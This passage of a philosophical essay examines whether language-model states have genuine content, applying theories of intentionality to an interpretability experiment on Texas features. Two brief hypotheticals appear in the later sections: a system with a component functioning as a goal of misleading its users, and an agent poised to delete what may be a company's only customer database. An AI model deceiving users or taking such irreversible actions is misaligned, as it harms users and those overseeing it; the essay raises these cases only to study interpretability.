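2. Unconscious beliefs and desires have the intrinsic kind. It is literally true that a sleeping person believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
3. Every state with intrinsic intentionality, conscious or not, has an aspectual shape.
4. Third-person facts about behaviour or the brain cannot capture aspectual shape.
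5. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing exists except processes in the brain, which are third-person facts.
6. So an unconscious state has an aspectual shape only in the sense that it is a possible conscious thought or experience.
7. What makes it a possible conscious thought is that these brain processes are capable of causing conscious thoughts.

Searle aimed this argument at cognitive science. Linguists often say that speakers unconsciously represent rules of grammar that nobody could ever become aware of. If Searle is right, the brain mechanisms that produce grammatical speech don't represent any rules. Likewise, a "Texas" feature in a network that could never be conscious would have only as-if content, however much researchers learned about its causes and effects.

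### Two ways to understand an aspect

The argument depends mostly on step 4, and the plausibility of that step depends on what an aspect is. When someone looks at a chair, she sees it from one side, at a certain distance and in a certain light. These are aspects of how the chair appears in her experience, and a description of her brain might well leave them out. But the difference between wanting water and wanting H2O could just be a difference in how the two desires connect with her beliefs and actions.

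If aspects are ways of appearing in experience, step 4 is plausible, but it is not obvious that every state with content has an aspect, as step 3 requires. If a state has an aspect whenever it represents its object in one way rather than another, step 3 is plausible, but step 4 needs more support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) attributes a similar objection to Robert Van Gulick, who argues that Searle's notion of aspectual shape covertly assumes consciousness and that the argument fails without this assumption. Barz (2007), in *Is there a conceptual connection between intentionality and consciousness?*, distinguishes two meanings of "aspectual shape" and two of "irreducibly subjective", and concludes that every version of the argument has at least one false premise.

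Kurthen and Linke (1995), in *The ontology of aspectual shape*, make a related objection to Searle's use of the word "ontology" for both aspects and unconscious states. They say he confuses three things: whether something is a fact, which properties make it the thing it is, and how it is present in experience. Even if neuroscience can't describe how a belief is present in experience, it could still be a fact about the brain that the belief exists and that it is this belief and not another. Steps 4 and 5 create a problem for unconscious beliefs only if both steps concern the same one of these three things.

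Shani (2007), in *Consciousness and the first person*, accepts that content involves a point of view but denies that a point of view requires consciousness. He thinks subjectivity is rooted in a more basic capacity for autonomous conduct. If so, an outside observer could at least investigate whether a network has a point of view by studying how far it directs its own behaviour.

### Texas and the Lone Star State

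Step 4 would be false if causal roles could capture aspects. A tourist might know that Austin is the capital of Texas but not that Texas is nicknamed "the Lone Star State". If asked, she could name the capital of Texas but not the capital of the Lone Star State. She could also read about the Lone Star State and form beliefs about it without connecting them with Texas. She would then have two ways of thinking of the same place, with different causes and effects.

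A network could contain the same difference. Researchers might find one group of components that responds to "Texas" and another that responds to "the Lone Star State", and find that the nickname group leads to the output "Austin" only by activating the Texas group. If they blocked the connection between the two groups, the model would still name the capital when asked about "Texas" but would fail when asked about "the Lone Star State". The nickname group might also have other effects, such as making the model more likely to mention the star on the state flag. These third-person facts would distinguish two representations of one place. If both expressions instead produced the same activations from some layer onwards, there would be good reason to say that the later layers don't distinguish the two aspects.

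Searle could reply that two states can differ in causal role without differing in aspect. Two locks that open to different keys have different causal roles, but neither lock presents anything under an aspect. This is true, but it is the general problem about content that Quine and Kripke raised, and the examples of water and H2O don't make that problem worse. The examples would give a separate reason to bring in consciousness only if wanting water and wanting H2O had different aspects and the same causal role. Their causal roles differ, because someone who wants water but has never heard of H2O may refuse a bottle labelled "H2O".

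### What the connection principle says

In *What Is The Connection Principle?* (1994), Fodor and Lepore argue that it is hard even to state Searle's conclusion properly. A good statement would have to be both plausible and in conflict with what cognitive scientists believe, and they couldn't find one.

On one version of this view, a creature that can never be conscious can't have any states with content. Fodor and Lepore find this plausible but harmless, since the unconscious states that cognitive scientists describe all belong to creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. But if language models can never be conscious, this version implies that they have no states with content, and it avoids the technical objection that Fodor and Lepore raise against the stronger version. They still say that Searle's only argument for a link with consciousness is that he can't think of anything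 else that would separate real content from as-if content. They add that he hasn't explained why the difference shouldn't depend on the humidity or the time of day.

On the stronger version, every unconscious state with content could have been conscious. If "could" means only that this is conceivable, few linguists would object. Someone who thinks that English speakers unconsciously accept a technical rule about noun phrases needn't deny that a pill might one day make those speakers aware of it. Nor would many linguists object if "could" means that somebody could consciously have a thought with the same content, because they consciously think about such rules themselves. The principle conflicts with cognitive science only if it means that the laws of nature would have allowed *that very state* to be conscious.

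Fodor and Lepore doubt this because making a state conscious changes its effects. People who have a word on the tip of their tongue do better than chance at guessing its first letter and number of syllables. On one account, the mind has a unit for each word, and the person remembers the word when the unit's activity crosses a threshold. Activity below the threshold has very different effects. What kind of mental state something is depends partly on its effects, so the state below the threshold may be one that could not have been conscious, just as a particular whisper perhaps could not have been a shout. They admit this is a technical objection.

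Searle can avoid it by saying that an unconscious state only has to be capable of *causing* a conscious thought with the right content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets his argument this way, and this interpretation fits step 7. But it's then harder to see how unconscious beliefs can be real.

### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

González-Castán points out that a seed can cause a tree, but nobody concludes that a seed is an unconscious tree. If an unconscious belief is only a brain state that can cause a conscious thought, it isn't clear why it should count as a belief. Searle wrote that "there is no aspectual shape at the level of the neurons", which seems to conflict with his claim that unconscious mental states have aspectual shapes. González-Castán argues that Searle needs unconscious beliefs to be beliefs, just as blue T-shirts are T-shirts, but that his account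 of the brain makes them like false diamonds, which aren't diamonds.

Unconscious beliefs explain what people do. In an example from Fodor and Lepore, a man puts sugar in his coffee to make it sweet, without consciously thinking "this will sweeten it." His belief about sugar explains his action, but only if it represents sugar under the right aspect. He might also believe that sucrose raises the boiling point of water, but that isn't why he reached for the bowl. In *Searle's unconscious mind*, Dunlop (2000) argues that on Searle's account unconscious states lack the aspectual shape they would need to explain actions in this way. The objection seems sound, because a capacity to cause a conscious thought later doesn't explain why someone reaches for the sugar now. The brain state that has this capacity might explain it, but if so, a third-person description can include the explanation.

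A disposition to have certain conscious thoughts isn't enough for a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who sincerely says he isn't sexist, and whose conscious thoughts agree, but who behaves in obviously sexist ways. It is natural to say, based on his behavior, that he has unconscious sexist beliefs.

This problem would arise even for a conscious AI system. Claude 3.5 Haiku used its Texas features to get from "Dallas" to "Austin" but did not mention Texas in its answer. If a model like that were conscious, its intermediate steps might still be unconscious. On Searle's view, to know whether those features had content, researchers would have to find out whether they could cause a conscious thought about Texas.

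### Experience as the source of content

Searle's argument is an early defence of what philosophers now call the phenomenal intentionality theory. *Phenomenal consciousness* is what it is like to be in a mental state, such as seeing red or being in pain. On the usual version of the theory, some states have content simply because of what it is like to be in them, and all other content depends at least partly on the content of those states.

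Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that experience and content are inseparable. When someone sees a red pen on a table, she sees the red as belonging to an object at a certain distance from her and in front of a chair, rather than having a bare sensation of red. Horgan and Tienson make a similar claim about thought. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be about going to see one's relatives or about relatives who come to stay. A reader might hear the same words in her head either way, but they say that the two ways of understanding the sentence feel different.

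Other defenders disagree about how much content experience provides directly. Brian Loar held that mainly sensory states get their content directly from experience, while thoughts get much of theirs from connections with other states that eventually lead back to experience. Angela Mendelovici holds that only conscious experience has content in the strict sense, so a sleeping person's belief about the Eiffel Tower has none. Uriah Kriegel holds that a state with no felt character has a given content if an ideal interpreter, who is perfectly rational and knows all the facts about physics and experience, would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. His view seems to allow a neural network that isn't conscious to have derived content, through the consciousness of a possible interpreter. But the interpreter would still need a reason to ascribe one content to the network rather than another.

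Many defenders say that the theory solves the problem of indeterminacy. No physical fact seems to settle whether a person is thinking about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, but defenders claim that the two thoughts feel different and that this difference gives them different contents. They say the same about plus and quus. Woodward thinks rival theories fail to provide determinate contents because of a deeper problem, which is that causal relations alone can't make anything about anything.

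The solution depends on abstract thoughts having a distinctive feel, and people who examine their own thoughts disagree about whether they do. Robert Wilson reports thinking that George Bush was President while imagining him giving a speech on television. When he had the same thought again after a short break, he noticed nothing distinctive. Even if abstract thoughts always have such a feel, Kripke's objection to treating meaning as an experience still applies.

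Adam Pautz has identified a further problem. The argument from indeterminacy assumes that our thoughts have determinate contents and that all the physical facts together don't determine them. If experience does determine them, then experience must be something over and above the physical facts. The phenomenal intentionality theory on its own doesn't have this consequence, because consciousness might turn out to be a physical process. But then some physical facts would determine content, which the argument denies, so defenders of the theory who accept physicalism can't use the argument.

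Consciousness may instead depend on content. Many philosophers think that experiences are conscious because of what they represent and how they represent it. On the reductive form of this view, a theory of content would come first and help explain consciousness. Examples like the red pen don't decide between the two views, because experience and content would go together on either view.

Some claims about the first-person perspective are also weaker than they appear. *Relational vs adverbial conceptions of phenomenal intentionality* (Bourget, 2019) describes Loar as holding that nobody can fully *understand* intentionality without the first-person perspective. If so, physical facts could still fix content, but someone who knew those facts and had no experience to draw on would not fully understand intentionality.

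### Bats, colours and beliefs

Two well-known arguments that may seem to support Searle are about consciousness, not content. In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Thomas Nagel argued that a scientist could learn everything about a bat's nervous system without knowing what it is like for the bat to find its way by echolocation. Frank Jackson's "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982) describes Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows all the physical facts about colour vision. Jackson argued that when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red, so her physical knowledge had left something out.

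But Mary could still know what other people believe and want. Before she leaves the room, she might work out that her neighbour believes the tomatoes are ripe and intends to pick one. If she can't fully grasp his belief that they are red, it is because she has never seen red. The conclusion that physical facts leave out the contents of beliefs in general requires the further premise that those contents depend on experience. Anyone who rejects this premise can accept both arguments and still hold that a third-person description settles what a system believes.

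Alvin Goldman extended Jackson's argument to propositional attitudes. He suggested that someone who had never felt doubt or disappointment would learn something new when she first felt them. She would plausibly learn how doubt feels, but she could already have known that her neighbour doubted that it would rain. Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet use the same kind of test to reach the opposite conclusion, because they think thoughts don't raise the puzzle that pains and colours do. Chalmers says the gap between physical or computational processes and consciousness is much more pronounced than any gap between those processes and propositional attitudes.

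### Attitudes without a mind

Interpretability researchers can avoid much of this dispute by looking only for Chalmers's generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. He calls this *nonmentalistic* interpretability. *Mentalistic* interpretability goes further and uses what researchers find inside a system to help determine whether it has genuine beliefs and desires. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief, and that arguments about which one is really belief will be at least partly verbal.

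Searle would presumably say that generalised attitudes are only as-if intentionality. But the as-if category covers very different cases. Saying that a stone rolling downhill wants to reach the valley adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity. If a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, the heating should come on at 65 and go off at 75, and turning the dial should change both temperatures. The claim that it has this goal can be false, for example if the dial isn't connected to anything. People can learn something about how a system works from ascriptions like this, whether or not they learn anything about a mind.

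Chalmers's definition avoids Searle's objection but not Quine's or Kripke's. A generalised attitude still has a content, and something still has to determine which content that is. It is easier to establish what kind of attitude a system has than what its content is, because the kind of attitude depends more clearly on what a state does. Fodor and Lepore deny that causal role determines content, but they think a doubt that functioned exactly like a conviction wouldn't be a doubt. On this view, an intervention could provide strong evidence that a state functions as a goal even if it remained unclear exactly what the goal was.

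Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line for language models in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They accept that current systems have capacities that support functional or "as-if" descriptions in terms of goals, memory and inference, but they treat intentionality, consciousness and understanding as separate questions, each needing its own evidence. They consider fluent text poor evidence because people tend to see a mind behind it, as they see faces in clouds. Cappelen and Dever, whom they discuss, observe that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA, an early chatbot, but survives long conversations with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

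That is a good reason to distrust impressions from conversation, but a weaker reason to distrust the interventions in the Dallas experiment. If Searle is right, however, the experiment can't show that the model has intrinsic content either, because all its evidence is third-person.

### With and without consciousness

Even if content requires consciousness, a mechanistic description could establish which internal states a network has, what causes them and what they do. It could also support claims about generalised attitudes and predict behaviour. A non-conscious system could contain a component that functions as the goal of misleading its users. The system would have no intention to deceive in Searle's sense, but its users would still end up with false beliefs, and researchers would have the same reason to look for the component.

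The description alone would not establish that the system genuinely believed or intended anything, because researchers would also have to know whether it was conscious and what its experience was like. Chalmers thinks researchers might one day be able to log a system's conscious states, but that this may require scientific theories of how physical or computational states give rise to consciousness. A record of the computation might also leave out the relevant facts. If consciousness depends on what a machine is made of, two machines could run the same network and only one have genuine beliefs. A full physical description would include the difference between them, but the weights and activations would not.

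If content doesn't require consciousness, researchers could discover what a network represents without first settling whether it is conscious. A mechanistic description, perhaps together with facts about the network's training and surroundings, could then be enough to show that it has genuine beliefs. But researchers would still have to determine which of those facts to use. For the network that adds modulo 113, they would need some basis other than consciousness for choosing between the rival readings.

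## Theories that say which third-person facts fix content

Philosophers have tried to supply such a basis with theories of content, which state the conditions that make an internal state about one thing rather than another. Chalmers rests his case for interpretability on these theories. If someone had a complete theory of content and knew every computational fact about a network, and any facts about its surroundings that the theory required, she could work out what the system believes and wants. Software that did this from moment to moment would produce the thought log he hopes for.

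No log could list all of a system's attitudes, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on without end. Chalmers would therefore record only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones, or let researchers search for the entries they need. He would also like the log to include the system's reasons, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. Without those links, a log might show that a chess program aims to move its queen but not that it does so to win.

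Chalmers concedes that nobody has anything close to a complete theory of content, and that it isn't obvious that one is possible. Researchers also lack a broad and reliable technique for finding attitudes. Probes detect only the propositions somebody thought to test for, and open-ended methods mostly list concepts rather than propositions. Nearly all of this work concerns states that resemble beliefs, and it isn't clear how to extend it to goals. Chalmers is more hopeful about theories that cover only some attitudes or some kinds of system.

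### Dogs and foxes

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces recent versions to Dennis Stampe, who asked in 1977 what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin Trudy. It is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Resemblance can't be the reason, because the photograph looks just as much like Trudy.

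But most states have too many causes for this to work. Suppose an image classifier contains a component, X, that activates when the classifier receives a picture of a dog. A picture of a fox in poor light sometimes activates X too, and it is natural to say that the classifier has then mistaken a fox for a dog. But if X represents whatever activates it, then X represents dogs or foxes, and the classifier was right about the fox. Mistakes become impossible, because anything that activates X is part of what X represents. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, since the theory replaces "dog" with the disjunction "dog or fox".

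One solution is to count only what activates X in normal conditions. In good light, for example, only dogs activate X. Fodor objected that X might then represent *dogs in good light*. He also asked why X should keep the same content in bad light, when one could just as well say that it means "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" in bad light.

Fred Dretske began with a strict kind of information, in which a state *indicates* something if, given suitable background conditions, the probability of that thing is one whenever the state occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it wouldn't if people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them. A state cannot indicate something false, so to allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, and that it can acquire this function through learning. Suppose a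 teacher makes sure that only dogs activate a learner's internal state X during training. If a fox activates X afterwards, the learner has mistaken it for a dog.

Fodor replied that learning has no clear end. He added that if the learner had seen a fox in poor light just before her training finished, it would have activated X, so perhaps she learned "dog or fox" all along. The teacher meant her to learn "dog", but a theory that relies on the teacher's intentions assumes the sort of thing it is supposed to explain.

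Both objections seem weaker for a network that learns from labelled pictures. Its training ends when the developers stop adjusting the weights. If they had included the fox in poor light, labelled "fox", the training procedure would have registered an error and changed the weights to make the answer "dog" less likely. This is a fact about the procedure, whatever anyone intended. If the labellers had also mistaken the fox for a dog, the procedure would have strengthened the response, and we could reasonably say that X means something broader than "dog". This reply is less useful for a language model, because the basic form of its training corrects only its guesses about the next token.

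Fodor's own solution, *asymmetric dependence*, does not mention learning. X means "dog" if dogs cause X and everything else that causes X does so only because dogs do. If dogs didn't activate X, foxes wouldn't either, but dogs could still activate it if foxes didn't. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a microelectrode could produce the same brain state whether or not dogs did. Interpretability researchers do the equivalent when they set an activation by hand, so X would fail Fodor's test in any network that researchers can edit. Fodor could exclude these cases by counting only causes that reach an intact system through its inputs. But then he would need to explain what makes a system intact, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that this seems to require an account of what it is for a system to work properly.

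### Reasoning with "and"

Theories based on information work well for perception and less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy, which don't cause anything the way dogs do. On functional-role theories, such as the one Ned Block defended in 1986, a state's content depends instead on how it interacts with other states and what it leads a person to infer or do. These theories work best for logical words. On a typical version, someone means conjunction by "and" if she is ready to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and each of A and B from "A and B". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used such a theory in 2022 to argue that at least some of a language model's words have meaning, even though the model has no contact with the things people use words to talk about.

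In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) object that an electronic AND gate follows the same pattern. Its output is high only when both inputs are high, but high and low could stand for bright and dim, or for nothing. They conclude that a role like this amounts to conjunction only if the items "and" joins already have contents that can be true or false.

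The gate also shows a more general weakness of functional roles. If an engineer reads high voltage as "true", the gate computes "and". If she reads high voltage as "false", the same gate computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false.

Defenders usually reply by connecting some of the roles to the world. If rain causes a state and that state makes someone take an umbrella, there are far fewer ways to reinterpret the state. Chalmers explains perception mainly in terms of information and thought mainly in terms of functional role, so abstract concepts get their content partly from their connections with perceptual ones. This reply works less well for a model that receives and produces only text, because its network connects directly only to tokens.

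### Maps

A map of Toronto represents the city partly because the relations between its lines match the relations between the streets. Structural theories apply this idea to internal states. They say that a group of states represents a group of things if the relations among the states match those among the things.

But one structure usually matches many things. The network that adds modulo 113, for example, matches the numbers in 112 ways. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a similar problem for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024). Huh and colleagues compared models by checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. They found that larger and more capable models agree more, even when one processes text and the other pictures, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure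 of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that this agreement shows only that the models organise their inputs in similar ways, not what any of their states is about. They also report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that larger models produce more matches by chance. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the effects disappeared, although some agreement about local structure remained.

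The usual reply is that a correspondence matters only if the system uses it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes this precise with four conditions. An internal state R of a system represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables the system to behave in robust ways that relate to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman thinks these conditions are enough for representation, without claiming that every representation meets them. He measures information as

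I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z),

where H(R) is how unpredictable R is on average, and H(R | z) is how unpredictable it remains once someone knows z.

For example, suppose that half of a network's inputs concern Texas and that R is active for exactly those inputs. Before anyone looks at the input, R is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so H(R) is one bit. Knowing whether the input concerns Texas removes all the uncertainty, so H(R | z) is zero and R carries one bit of information about Texas. But if the word "Texas" occurs in exactly the same inputs, R also carries one bit of information about the word. The other conditions would have to determine whether R represents Texas or the word, and they can't easily do so when the network only produces text. Yetman takes no position on whether language models represent only text or also the wider world.

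Nicholas Shea's theory, which covers both correlations and structural correspondences, ties content more closely to success. Shea holds that correct representations explain why behaviour succeeds and incorrect ones explain why it fails. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder by many different routes, and it is much simpler to explain this by saying that the squirrel represents where the feeder is than by describing its nerves and muscles separately for each route. Yetman objects that someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. That is true, but we know it is a map of Toronto because somebody drew it as one. Nobody designed a network's states to represent particular things, and if those states never helped the network succeed at anything, it would be hard to say what they represented.

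### What a state is for

The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on both temperature and air pressure, so someone could use the same tube to measure either. The mercury indicates temperature because measuring temperature is the thermometer's function. *Teleological* theories, or teleosemantics, explain the content of mental states in this way, usually by appealing to biological functions. Suppose some rabbits are born with neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs catch fewer of these rabbits, so more of them survive and reproduce, and eventually all the rabbits have the neurons. The neurons are there because they responded to dogs, so responding to dogs is their function, just as the heart's function is to pump blood. They can fail at this function by firing when there is no dog, as a heart can fail to pump. According to Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics,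 teleological (teleosemantics)*, these theories handle the possibility of error better than their naturalistic rivals do.

But the rabbits also survived because they froze at anything that *looked like* a dog. Dretske found the same problem in certain ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that pull them down towards oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

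Ruth Millikan looks at the *consumer* of a representation, the system that uses it, rather than the producer. The mechanism that moves a bacterium benefits from the magnets only when they point away from oxygen, which favours the first reading. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) treats monkeys' alarm calls in the same way, so a call's content depends on how the monkeys that hear it behave. Karen Neander gives more weight to what the producer has the function of responding to, which favours the magnetic field as the content instead. On the rabbits, they jointly point out that dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes don't. Nicholas Agar replied that by the same reasoning the neurons should represent *predators* of a certain sort rather than dogs.

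All these theories make present content depend on history. Donald Davidson described a case in 1987 that is awkward for them. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. This Swampman walks and talks as the man would, but nothing in him evolved or learned to do anything, so on a strictly historical theory he has no thoughts. Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Shea holds that Swampman has no settled contents at first but acquires them once he starts to interact with his surroundings, learn from feedback and develop stable patterns of success.

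Swampman could never exist in practice, but engineers can make a close software analogue. Suppose a company trains a network and copies its weights onto a second machine. The copy has never learned anything itself, but the developers made it because the original worked. Its states are therefore there because of what the original's states did, so on a historical theory the copy can plausibly inherit their functions. A historical theory should allow this, since almost every language model that people use is such a copy.

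A network with hand-set weights is harder to classify. If an engineer chose each number for what it would do, the network's states have functions, as a trackpad has the function of moving a cursor, but those functions depend on her intentions. Most teleological theories aim to explain content without assuming intentions, so the network's content could only be borrowed from hers. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights, the network would be like Swampman. Shea's answer may not apply, because a network with fixed weights doesn't learn from feedback, although the developers might keep it in use because it works, which is a kind of selection.

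It is also unclear whether ordinary training counts as selection. Natural selection keeps some variants and discards others, while training adjusts one set of numbers in small steps. Justin Garson has argued that a process can count as selection without reproduction, as long as it retains some things and not others because of what they do. Training probably qualifies on this broader account, since it strengthens connections that reduce errors.

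The trained, copied, hand-set and random networks would respond identically to every input and every intervention. Someone who had only the weights could not tell which network she was studying, so she could not tell whether its apparent errors were real. But she could predict its behavior equally well in all four cases.

### The best interpretation

Interpretivists begin with the whole system rather than its individual states. They hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the most sense of what it does. The radical interpreters of Davidson and Lewis look for these beliefs and desires. In Daniel Dennett's similar approach, the *intentional stance*, an observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

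The main difficulty for interpretivism is that changes in one part of an interpretation can compensate for changes in another. A chess program that moves its queen may want to win and believe that this is the best move, or it may want to lose and believe that this is the worst. Interpretivists reply that the second interpretation violates the principle of charity because it makes the program wrong about nearly every position it evaluates. This is a good reply for chess, where one interpretation is much worse than the other.

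For a language model, the choice between interpretations can be closer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin", it might have believed that Austin is the capital of Texas and wanted to give a true answer, or it might have believed that "Austin" was the likeliest next word and wanted to continue the text in a likely way. Both interpretations make the answer rational. They predict different answers on topics where many people write the same falsehood, because a system that wants to give true answers won't repeat the falsehood if it knows better. Chalmers notes that developers usually add a later training stage that rewards true answers, if imperfectly. He adds that a system may need mostly true beliefs about the world to predict text well. So the first interpretation might describe a model's beliefs correctly even if it was wrong about what the model wants.

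Language models also give different answers to the same question when people word it differently. Chalmers compares this to what Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where there is no simple answer to whether a person believes something. An interpretivist can easily accept this, because on that view a system has no definite belief on a subject if no single interpretation is best. A good thought log would then have to record that the system has no definite belief.

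### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) contains the best-known argument for externalism, the view that meaning "ain't in the head", as Putnam put it. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is another substance, XYZ, instead of H2O. Nobody could tell the two liquids apart by looking at or drinking them. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth may be exactly alike on the inside, but when they say "water", the woman on Earth refers to H2O while her double refers to XYZ.

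Suppose that people on each planet train a language model on their own books and websites, at a time when nobody has analysed the liquid. The two collections of text could be identical, and so could the resulting weights and activations. If Putnam is right and the models' words refer to anything, one model's word "water" refers to H2O and the other's refers to XYZ. Someone with only a complete description of one network could not tell which liquid its word refers to. They could if the description also covered the planet and how the network came to be connected with it.

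Chalmers describes three ways for interpretability research to accommodate externalism. The first is to also give the interpreter facts about the environment, though it isn't obvious how to specify these in advance and researchers may not know some of them. The second is to record only *narrow* content, which depends on nothing outside the system. Chalmers thinks all mental states have narrow content as well as wide content, which depends on their surroundings. The woman and her double differ in wide content, but both think of something like *the clear liquid around here*. The third is a compromise that uses environmental facts where they are available and relatively narrow descriptions where they aren't. He thinks replacing "water" with "the clear liquid around here" loses little when the purpose is to explain what a system does.

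The phrase "around here" doesn't suit a language model very well, since a model can run in several data centres at once. *The clear liquid that the people who wrote these texts drink* would be closer. Describing only narrow content sometimes leaves out important information. An AI agent might be about to delete a database that is either a disposable test copy or the only record of a company's customers. If the two look the same to the agent, its plan has the same narrow content in both cases, which is to delete *the database at the other end of this connection*. A log of narrow contents would record the plan correctly, but nobody could tell from it whether to stop the agent.

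### Borrowed names

Externalism can also make it easier for a system to have content. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words can refer to things the model knows almost nothing about, because people's words can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate the argument with Lucy, who has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Her only belief about Peano is wrong, so it can't connect her word to him. She refers to him because she got the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that language models also get their words from texts in which people used them to refer to things, even if the models see only the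 words' form.

Saul Kripke, whose work on names Mandelkern and Linzen draw on, held that to borrow a name, a speaker must also intend to use it for whatever the people he got it from used it for. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark, his word no longer refers to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think this intention can be little more than an intention to take part in a language that other people speak. They don't claim to have shown that a language model can have it, but they know of no clear argument that it can't.

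Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a use of a word has a meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions. They argue that language models lack these intentions, so the models' outputs mean nothing. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge her statement false. If so, "bat" had the meaning she intended, not the one her listeners would naturally give it. They extend this to all words, because any sound could have meant anything, and something about the speaker has to connect her with one set of conventions rather than another.

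They don't require her to think about any of this. It is enough that she has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and that the first is what led her to speak. They then give several reasons for denying that language models have anything similar:

- Software divides text into tokens by how often strings of letters occur, so a token may not be a unit of meaning at all.
- The token for "bat" receives the same list of numbers whether the text is about mammals or cricket.
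- The same kind of network can process images, proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it records which of these its numbers stand for.
- Training teaches the model only to predict tokens, and it chooses each one partly at random.

The point about "bat" holds only for the list of numbers with which a token enters the network. Later layers combine it with information from the surrounding tokens, so the activations for "bat" can be very different in a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The point about images and proteins seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to brains, where neurons send the same kind of electrical pulse whether they carry information about sights or sounds. In the Dallas experiment, researchers found an intermediate state that helps explain the model's answer, much as Sita's concept helps explain what she says. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that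 this state represents a pattern among tokens, not a place, since they say that if language models have implicit beliefs at all, these concern statistical relations between tokens. But that is a claim about what the state represents, so it needs support from a theory of content. Their argument can't provide that support, because it relies on the claim.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from language models, and say this happens because users treat the output as if a competent speaker had produced it. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers, which have no intentions but still produce meaningful pages. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopy is meaningful only because the machine preserves what the author wrote, whereas a language model produces new sentences.

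Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), are also cautious about inherited reference, for a reason closer to teleosemantics. They suggest that a causal link to human language may not be enough for reference unless the system has also acquired, through learning or selection, functions that involve the world. They add that even if a model's words refer, it doesn't follow that the model intends to assert anything or deceive anyone. It also doesn't follow that its internal states refer. A parrot could repeat the name "Peano" without having any internal state that stands for him.

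### The Texas state under each theory

In the Dallas experiment, researchers swapped Texas features for California ones. The Texas features could stand for Texas itself, for the word "Texas", or for only a step toward "Austin". None of the philosophers above wrote about this case, but we can apply their theories to it.

According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), theories of mental content require a causal or informational link between a state and the external thing it is about. A text-only model is linked to Texas only through what people have written. This makes little difference on an informational theory of content, because the model's features correlate with texts about Texas and, through them, with facts about the place.

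It makes a large difference for Fodor's theory. If people renamed Texas tomorrow, the old word would still activate the features, but new texts about the place might not. If the word stopped activating the features, the place would lose its main way of activating them. So the connection with the place depends on the connection with the word, and not the other way round, which suggests that the features represent the word. But other expressions, such as "Dallas" and "the Lone Star State", may activate the features independently. If they do, no single connection is basic, and Fodor's theory may assign the features no content.

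To apply a teleological theory, we need to know what the features did that made training keep them. In initial training, they helped predict words, so their function might be only to make "Austin" more likely in the right places. If later training rewarded true answers about geography, their function would more plausibly be to keep track of Texas.

| Theory | What the features most plausibly represent | Facts needed to decide |
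|---|---|---|
| Information | Texas and words for it, with no clear way to choose | Which texts activate the features, and what those texts correlate with in the world |
| Asymmetric dependence | The word "Texas", or perhaps nothing | Which connections would survive if others broke |
| Functional role, inside the network only | A step from "Dallas" to "Austin" | What activates the features and what they activate |
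| Structural correspondence | Texas or its name, depending on the task | How the features relate to those for other places, and what counts as success |
| Learned function | A step towards "Austin" after word prediction alone, and perhaps Texas if training rewarded truth | What the features did during training that made it keep them |
| Interpretivism | Texas, if the best interpretation includes the belief that Dallas is in Texas | The model's answers across many subjects and, for Lewis, its internal workings |
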